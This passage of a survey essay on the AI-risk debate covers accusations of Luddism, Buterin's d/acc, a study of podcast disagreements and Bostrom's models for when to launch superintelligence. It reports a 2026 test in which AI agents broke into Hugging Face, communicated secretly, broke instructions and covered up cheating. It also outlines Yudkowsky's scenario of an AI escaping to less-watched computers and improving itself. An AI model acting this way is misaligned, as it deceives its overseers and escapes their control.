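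Such a bargain mainly protects people who already have the job. It may raise prices for everyone else, or send the work to places without a union. It also does nothing about the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because a superintelligence nobody can control is just as dangerous whether a billionaire or a workers' co-operative owns it. A modern Luddite could reply that who decides still matters, because a few companies are choosing whether to build one without asking anybody else. Many e/accs also fear concentrated power, but the Luddites look to unions and the law for protection rather than to open competition.

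Some people who call themselves Luddites want more than better terms for how technology is used. In her 1990 manifesto, Chellis Glendinning called for dismantling several technologies, including television, genetic engineering and computers. A screenwriter who wants a say in how studios use AI might not support dismantling any of them.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that both camps overestimate how quickly AI will change the world. In AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan explains in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that a "normal" technology can still be transformative. He expects changes on the scale of an industrial revolution, but over decades, with people remaining in control.

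Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, and people reorganise their work around the products. They argue that the last stage is slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's edition of *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of programs that predict crime, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children. Most still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, largely because it is hard to check that a more complex model is safe.

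Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer "resilience" to drastic controls. They want societies to limit the damage from accidents and attacks, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital with good back-ups can recover whether a criminal or an AI broke into its computers. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and think drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

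AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has "speed limits", and that people can rely on controlling an AI without giving it the right aims. Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would offer little reassurance if a developer could use AI to build better AI, because only that developer would need to adopt it. But a very capable system inside a laboratory would still have to overcome the outside world's defences before it could do much harm there, so resilience could help.

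Both sides could cite events from the summer of 2026. During a test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that the agents communicated secretly on message boards, violated their instructions and covered up their cheating. The break-in did not require any bank or hospital to adopt AI. But the article finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own will, and better security might have kept them out.

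In September a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Many commentators either accepted the danger as real and close, or dismissed the warnings as hype or a plot to win favourable regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in an October essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the warnings could be sincere but wrong, which is easy to forget in an argument about motives.

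Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with effective altruists that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for one or two dollars per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, they found his wording somewhat exaggerated but said experts should study the possibility.

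They complain that extinction gets the attention. They estimate that the summer's break-ins received "orders of magnitude" less coverage than Coxon's resignation, which they say is because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. But the comparison does not show that one story displaced the other. Without Coxon, newspapers might have written about something other than AI, and some readers may have heard of the break-ins only because of him.

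### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and "differential". In his essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life much better and that delaying it usually does harm, but he thought that superintelligent AI might be different. He suggested speeding up the technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack.

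Buterin's proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but he adds that a defence should not put one government or company in charge of everyone else. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

If each person with a new respiratory disease infected 2.5 others, air filters and ultraviolet lamps in public buildings that prevented 40 per cent of infections would reduce that figure to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If cheap home tests and early warnings from sewage monitoring prevented 40 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would die out. These measures do not have to work perfectly, they do not help anyone make a virus, and they would be as useful against a natural disease as against a weapon. A program that designs more contagious viruses would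 fail Buterin's test, even if it had some use in vaccine research.

AI is harder to sort because whether it favours attack or defence depends on who has it and how quickly they act, and may change from one month to the next. An AI that can find security flaws in a computer network favours defence if the network's owners use it before attackers do and install the repairs quickly. Otherwise it favours attack. Sorting technologies also doesn't settle what to do if a superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready.

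Buterin took up that problem in a second essay in January 2025. He first proposed legal liability for the harm AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency. Large AI machines would run only if they received new electronic signatures every week from several international bodies. A signature would work for all the machines or for none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a single rival.

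This is a large concession from Buterin, who distrusts central control, since the bodies that held the keys could still threaten to stop everybody. But he did not give up on defence. In July 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligence may kill humanity with engineered diseases. He objected that the same advances would by then have given other people much better protection against disease and hacking. He still thought slowing the arrival of superintelligence would be safer.

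### Combinations that fit neither camp

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, examine a different pair of camps. Journalists often contrast "AI ethics", which deals with harms such as discrimination, with "AI safety", which deals with the loss of control. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree mainly about how likely a loss of control is, but also find a good deal of agreement. Both camps believe that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, want regulation, and fear that mistakes in today's designs will be hard to reverse.

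People also disagree about many other questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether its developers' power threatens democracy, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful systems freely. Their answers may be correlated, but many people combine them in ways that fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting everyone into two groups makes conflict worse, partly because it leaves fewer people who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other. They give examples of people with mixed views but don't count them, and say they know of no comprehensive map of opinion.

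Opinion also varies within a single camp. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong aims, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these disagreements are.

News coverage tends to hide this variety. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that reporters accept people from the AI industry as experts, whether enthusiastic or frightened, but ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. The writers in Breakthrough Journal are hard to place in any of these groups. They have defended technology against environmentalists for years and reject estimates of the probability of doom, but they want governments to deal with the damage that criminals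 or states could do with AI.

Three questions are enough to separate people whom the two-camp picture puts together:

| | Could advanced AI kill everyone? | Should people slow it down? | Would they welcome a posthuman future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, with anything like present methods | Yes, until they know how to build it safely | Yes, if it goes well |
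| Torres | Yes, though superintelligence is not close | Yes, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | No |
| Buterin | Possibly | Yes, with drastic cuts only in an emergency | Yes, by choice |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They reject the usual argument, but think AI can worsen other disasters | No drastic limits; strengthen defences instead | Not part of their argument |

Torres is the hardest to place. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that the race to superintelligence should stop, but Yudkowsky's view of the posthuman future is closer to Verdon's. Torres thinks nobody could keep a superintelligence under control, and so sees no point in a pause to let safety research catch up. Brennan points out that Torres attacks Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes as a last resort, and asks how Torres's own permanent moratorium could be enforced without a similar threat.

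## Is caution about AI a form of Luddism?

Torres and Yudkowsky want to stop the race to superintelligence for very different reasons. Calling them both Luddites implies that those reasons matter less than a shared dislike of new machines. The accusation can also rest on a more respectable argument, that people have raised alarms about new technology for two centuries and have usually been wrong.

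### The 2015 Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its Luddite Award and invited the public to choose the worst of them in an online poll:

- "alarmists", including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who warned of an AI apocalypse
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots"
- Vermont and other states that limited automatic number-plate readers
- governments in Europe, China and elsewhere that favoured taxi drivers over the users of car-sharing services
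- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driving licences
- Wyoming, for in effect outlawing citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting innovation in broadband
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- Ohio and other states that banned red-light cameras

Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". In the report that went with the nominations, ITIF (2015) said that neo-Luddites want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The definition is much broader than this description, which fits hardly anyone. It includes, for example, a doctor who wants another year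 of trials for a new drug.

The definition also covers businesses that want to keep out a competitor. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), the previous year's award went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas for preventing Tesla from selling cars in its own stores. ITIF had therefore sided with Musk's company a year before it gave the award to a group that included him. It had also nominated the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. boundary 2 online remarked that this might be the first time anyone had accused the foundation of harbouring neo-Luddites.

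The AI alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote. When ITIF announced the result in January 2016, its president, Robert Atkinson, asked whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology who had nevertheless done "a disservice to the public" and given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, put this concession just under the headline. It changes the accusation, because Atkinson was now claiming that the two men's warnings would do as much harm as if they disliked technology, not that they actually disliked it.

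The Kurzweil Library quotes his warning that a continued campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for research on how to control it. He asked which legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race. The Kurzweil Library added that ITIF had left out OpenAI, which Musk and others had just founded with a $1 billion commitment.

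Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark replied three days after the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had intensified. Investment grew enormously over the next decade, even as the warnings grew louder, and some of it came from people who were afraid of AI. It might have grown even faster without the warnings, and private investment doesn't directly measure what Atkinson worried about, which was how legislators would react.

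Russell and Tegmark also objected that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue. If so, ITIF's definition did not fit them in 2015, though it fits better now. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, published the 2023 pause letter, and Bove (2026) describes Russell as warning that the big technology companies are gambling with the future of the species. Atkinson could reasonably say that he foresaw this, but his definition covers anyone who wants to hold back a technology, for good reasons or bad.

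### The argument from past false alarms

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied to such warnings that "at the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared". ITIF had studied in detail the fear that machines cause unemployment. ITIF (2013) observed that whenever unemployment had risen over the previous century, some people had blamed machines, and that some had predicted permanent mass unemployment. In testimony to a Californian state commission, ITIF said its review found that high productivity goes with lower unemployment.

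Someone could turn this record into an argument about AI as follows:

1. People have raised many alarms about new technologies.
2. Most of these alarms proved wrong or greatly exaggerated.
3. The alarm about AI resembles them.
4. It is therefore probably wrong too, and anyone who raises it should have unusually good evidence.

This is a base-rate argument, which means that it starts from how often similar claims have been true. It makes no assumption about anyone's motives, so it is fairer than calling people Luddites. It also leaves room for evidence about the particular case, which should change the starting estimate by a simple rule:

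odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the alarm is sound ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose that 2 in 100 comparable past alarms were sound, and that the evidence about AI is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds that the danger is real then rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 per cent. If 10 in 100 comparable alarms were sound, the same evidence would give about 53 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the choice of which past alarms to count.

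ITIF counted a very broad range of disputes as Luddism. Atkinson wanted policymakers to "recognize the pattern" among the ten nominees, but they had little in common. The disputes about taxis and paper labels involved established businesses, and number-plate readers raise privacy questions. None of those objections depended on the idea that a machine might escape its owners' control. A few months later, Atkinson (2016) treated several fears about AI in the same way in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*. His five "myths", as listed by WRAL TechWire (2016), were that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity.

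Evidence against one of these fears may not count against another. Employment has repeatedly recovered after new machines displaced workers, which is good evidence that machines do not usually cause lasting mass unemployment. AI could break this pattern if it learned newly created jobs as quickly as people did. But the record is poor evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

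A fair count would also include the alarms that were justified. ACM Ubiquity describes the supposed dangers of vaccination, genetically modified food and electromagnetic fields as unsubstantiated or bogus, but asks whether supporters of nuclear non-proliferation and of the treaty to protect the ozone layer were Luddites too. Justified alarms are easy to undercount because, if governments act on a warning and the disaster does not happen, people may later remember the warning as exaggerated.

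One could count only warnings from people in the field concerned. Russell and Tegmark compare worried AI researchers with the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, after which both sciences kept flourishing. The examples are impressive, but Russell and Tegmark picked them because they turned out well. Bill Joy was also an insider, and the self-copying machines he feared in 2000 have not appeared.

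Many people who work on AI are worried about it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys seemed to put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Their expertise in building AI doesn't make them good at forecasting extinction.

Predictions that a technology would kill everyone have all been wrong so far, but no one would have survived to record a correct one. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, ridicules the inference that machines cannot kill millions of people because they have never done so. He draws his own comparison from other species. Chimpanzees, he says, probably have better short-term memories than humans but survive only because humans allow it. The less intelligent side has done very badly in that comparison, but chimpanzees did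 not design humans or test them first, as people can with AI.

There is no neutral rule for choosing the right comparison. People who think of AI as a tool compare it with looms and electricity, while those who see it as a new kind of agent compare it with the arrival of humans among the apes. The record of false alarms is a good reason to distrust exact dates and near-certain predictions of doom, but a much weaker reason to neglect safety research or testing, which would be worth paying for even if the chance of disaster were only 2 per cent.

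### Nuclear engineers and radioactive toothpaste

In the same article, published in 2019, Russell called the accusation of Luddism "completely misdirected" and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out the need to control the fission reaction. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions ignore the lives AI could save, and Mark Zuckerberg had said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

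He also argued that Etzioni and Zuckerberg had the relation between risks and benefits backwards. If AI had no benefits, nobody would try to build it, so there would be no danger. If developers fail to control the risks, the benefits will never arrive. He pointed to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before Chernobyl.

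An accelerationist could draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, that the public's fear did more damage than the accidents. Countries that gave up reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. Russell could answer that the fear followed real accidents, and that preventing the accidents would have prevented much of the fear. Both arguments are plausible, and neither requires hostility to technology.

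The comparison with engineers fits some cautious people better than others. In 2019 Russell proposed a better design to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people may have specified badly. His profession has welcomed the proposal. *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), from AAAI, the field's scientific association, announces a $25,000 prize for Russell, partly for his "leadership in creating the field of AI safety".

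Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants everyone to stop. If every known type of nuclear reactor were certain to explode, an engineer could reasonably demand that the world close all of them, even if the demand seemed more like politics than engineering. People would have to judge that demand by examining the reactors, not the engineer's feelings about electricity.

Katja Grace defends people who do not want anyone to build a dangerous system. Under the heading "Technological choice is not luddism", she writes that some technologies are better than others, and that a good vision of the future should contain the better ones. For someone who believes that AGI is very likely to destroy the world, she argues, leaving it out of a technological utopia is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste there". She says that a Luddite, in everyday speech, is someone who rejects progress when it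 takes the form of technology, and that avoiding this mistake does not require accepting every technology, including those that are not progress.

Grace's argument shows that a person can consistently love technology and oppose AGI, but not that AGI resembles radioactive toothpaste, which is the point in dispute. It could also excuse someone who had opposed vaccines, genetically modified crops, mobile-phone masts and then AI. That person could describe each as a separate technological choice, but "Luddite" would be a fair summary of all four. Grace adds in a footnote that the real Luddites probably also thought the changes they faced were the opposite of progress, and she wonders whether they were wrong to resist them. Many of them accepted some machines and opposed others, so the comparison with the historical Luddites may be less insulting than intended.

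### What podcast guests disagree about

If caution about AI were mostly a dislike of technology, we would expect the arguments to be mainly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which were released between April 2018 and March 2026 and include long interviews with many scientists and technology executives.

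Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks of AI and divided it into conclusions and premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments, and added unstated premises that speakers seemed to assume. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 106 of those as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

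Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, producing 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of them. The researchers searched these 7,526 pairs for contradictory premises and picked out the "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement in the pair.

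| Type of premise | Share of premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about how AI would work or what would happen, only about a ninth were about values, and the rest were about definitions. Optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of premises once the researchers had adjusted for topic, though the pessimists' arguments were slightly longer.

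One comparison is between Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who appeared in separate episodes. Andreessen argued that claims about existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than to science. He also found them contradictory, because they involve a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a badly worded rule could derail it. Yudkowsky said that because companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, a system that understood its situation and could find security flaws might escape to less closely watched computers and improve itself there until it could kill everyone.

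The models found four disagreements between the two men. The two root disagreements were over whether such arguments contain any testable claims and whether they are self-contradictory. Neither concerns whether technology is good. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the men disagree partly about what kind of claim should count as evidence. That disagreement may be shrinking, since parts of the sequence Yudkowsky describes can now be tested. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get out of a test and into another company's computers, but not that they could carry out the rest of the sequence.

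The AI pioneer Yann LeCun made a version of the base-rate argument when he said that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that an existential risk allows no second chance. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but one of their three root disagreements is whether the historical pattern applies to a mistake nobody could recover from.

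The study has several weaknesses as a test of the charge of Luddism. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The categories are also rough. Andreessen's complaint about testability counts as a "fact", though it is about scientific method. More importantly, someone who dislikes machines may express that dislike as a gloomy forecast they sincerely believe. Koçak and colleagues say they analyse only the reasoning people express and make no claim about why people argue as they do. A podcast of this kind also probably has few guests who reject AI outright, so the results are little guide to how common such people are among the public.

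Still, the method can detect a dispute about values when the speakers have one. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, said that 80 per cent of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was uneasy about AI personas on dating sites because he values real human contact. Nothing he said contradicts Kuyda's figure, and a higher figure would not address his concern. The models found three disagreements between Kuyda and Huberman, all of them about values.

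### When the label fits

Huberman objected to one use of AI. In its modern sense, "Luddite" fits someone who would oppose AI in general even if it were safe and useful and everyone shared in the benefits. Chellis Glendinning, who wanted to dismantle computers altogether, comes close. Others may think that writing, drawing and friendship should remain human activities however well a machine performs them, and some would say the same of everything AI does. This can be a serious moral position, and calling it Luddism does not refute it, even if the label is fairly accurate.

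Torres is a borderline case. Torres would reject superintelligence even if it went well, so no safety result would remove the objection. But Torres accepts AI systems with a defined purpose, so the label "Luddite" fits badly.

A useful question about any speaker is what finding would make them drop their objection. Suppose researchers learned to read an AI system's aims directly, used them to predict how it would behave in new situations, and kept succeeding as the systems became more capable. Someone whose real worry is loss of control should then be willing to proceed, as Yudkowsky's institute has said it would be. If a speaker responded only with one new objection after another, dislike of AI would become a more likely explanation, though people can honestly have several reasons for the same view.

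Someone who would accept a technology "once we know it is safe" should say in some detail, before the results come in, what would count as knowing. Otherwise the condition could postpone the technology forever. Yampolskiy is a harder case, because he thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible and compares such control to a perpetual motion machine. No ordinary test would satisfy him, but a mistake in his argument for impossibility should change his mind. His view need not come from a dislike of technology, just as a physicist can reject perpetual motion without disliking engines.

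A person's record on other technologies is also useful evidence of whether their caution about AI is Luddism, and it is harder to change to suit an argument. Musk builds rockets and electric cars, and Yudkowsky has defended vaccines and steam engines for most of his life. Accelerationists, in turn, should say what would make them more cautious. Andreessen demands testable claims from people who believe in catastrophe, so it is fair to ask him which test result would persuade him to accept a delay.

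## What delay would cost and whether a slowdown is possible

Nick Bostrom has written two papers on what would be lost by a delay. In the first, from 2003, he put safety far ahead of speed, but in the 2026 paper he suggested that people should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence within a few years. His conclusions differ mostly because he started from everyone who might ever live in the first paper and considered only people who are already alive in the second.

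### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. By this reasoning, settling it one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

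He then compared this with the loss from never settling there. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk would waste the same amount on average. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

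The conclusion depends on treating the creation of a happy person as a benefit comparable to saving one. Many people reject that, and Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, not because it prevents others from being born. By that measure, extinction would be a huge disaster, cutting about 40 years from each life, but in the same range as poverty and disease. If some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy a much better future, they would also have a strong reason to want it soon. Bostrom said that someone with this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, but he did not work out the balance.

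### Bostrom's 2026 calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out what would be lost by delaying superintelligence. He compares building it to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. He argues that leaving things as they are is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

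His first model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, people alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

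(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few safety advocates want humanity to go without superintelligence forever, so a model of when to launch is more useful. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a constant rate r. The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is then

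t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and a negative answer means launching at once. For example, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. Bostrom's other results include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
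| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and research makes slow but real progress. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting for it usually helps little, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough.

The results are sensitive to assumptions on which reasonable people could differ. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, distant centuries of life lose most of their value and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again. If, in addition, each extra year matters a little less to someone who already has many, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom rightly advises readers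 not to fixate on the exact numbers.

He puts more weight on a version with two stages. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet. In the second, developers have it but have not released it, so they can test the real system instead of guessing about it. He expects safety research to go much faster for a while once the second stage begins. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until developers have AGI and then pausing before they release it.

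In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists and carries a 20 per cent risk. Research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for one year, and 5 per cent after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which is exactly when the assumed period of fast progress ends, with the risk down to about 10.5 per cent. A short pause is therefore best if the useful work takes a short time, but the model offers no separate evidence that it will, and it may take much longer. The plan also requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain by carrying on, and a company that followed only the first half of the advice would reach the danger sooner without pausing.

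### Whom to count

Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it left out future people. In the LessWrong comments, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a sum of healthy life-years leaves out such wishes. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. That is a fair answer about children, but he left the wish for the world not to end for a possible later paper about extinction risk.

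Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the person-affecting stance "deeply sociopathic". He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another reader defended Bostrom by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom said that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any.

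He was right about this, and a little concern for later generations makes a large difference. One reader, who found *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, re-ran the model with a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting eight months gives people now alive about 1,120 more years on average. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

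Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity the launch is expected to kill. On that reading, the first model gives a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same score as a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that plan. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He is less careful in his abstract, where he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

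An average can also hide who benefits. If superintelligence gave 3,000 billionaires 1,400 years of life and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by a few hours. Bostrom's case for haste depends on the treatment reaching nearly everyone, including the old and the poor, who he argues have most to gain from an early launch.

He wrote that his analysis does not on its own support any policy, and said in the comments that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* (2026) with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom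 also took the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a fraction d of people die each year and that a safe superintelligence would save them all. The chance that the launch kills everyone is p if it happens now and q if it happens in a year. An immediate launch leaves an expected fraction 1 − p of people alive. Waiting leaves (1 − d)(1 − q). So for people now alive, the year is worth it when

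p − q > d(1 − q)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If q is 10 per cent, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.68 percentage points, from 10.68 to 10 per cent. Around 62 million people would die during the wait, but each had a one-in-ten chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway, so the expected loss is about 56 million lives. Lowering the risk by 0.68 points saves the same number in expectation. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk from about 16.5 to 10 per cent.

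Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would raise the one-year requirement to 2.25 points. He gets that rate by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With 0.75 per cent in his formula, the eight-month wait in the earlier example becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but correcting for this would still leave the wait much closer to a decade than to eight months.

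The two sides estimate the risk of catastrophe very differently. Verdon thinks it is close to zero. If it is below 0.75 per cent, even a year's delay that removed it completely would not make up for the deaths during that year. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain with present methods. If the risk were 95 per cent, a year's delay would be worth it even if it reduced the risk by only 0.04 percentage points, because nearly everyone who died during the delay would have died soon afterwards anyway.

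Safety advocates and accelerationists also disagree about whether a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. Safety advocates expect researchers to use the time well, while accelerationists expect people to learn more by building systems and fixing them. If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove about a sixteenth of it to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because researchers can count the faults they find in an AI system but cannot convert that count into a probability of extinction.

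The assumption that a safe superintelligence would save everyone at once favours speed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would reject it. But slow spread alone would not much change the number of deaths caused by delay. If a treatment takes twenty years to reach everyone, starting a year later also means finishing a year later, so roughly as many people miss it as if it had reached everyone at once. Delay would cause fewer deaths if AI never prevented most deaths, or if other research would have prevented them in the meantime. If safe AI would save only a tenth of the people who die each year, reducing the risk by 0.07 points would be enough to offset the deaths from a year's delay.

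Grace thinks that narrower AI systems could make a lot of progress against ageing while developers held back the dangerous ones. Andreessen and More could answer that the most capable systems would find cures sooner. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would kill far fewer of them within five years, his results would change, and it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the wait, and any such risk that a superintelligence would have prevented counts as part of d.

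Longtermists would count future people too, so for them almost any reduction in the risk would be enough to justify a pause. But a pause that moved development to more reckless people could make q larger than p, and then nobody who accepted the calculation, longtermist or not, would want it.

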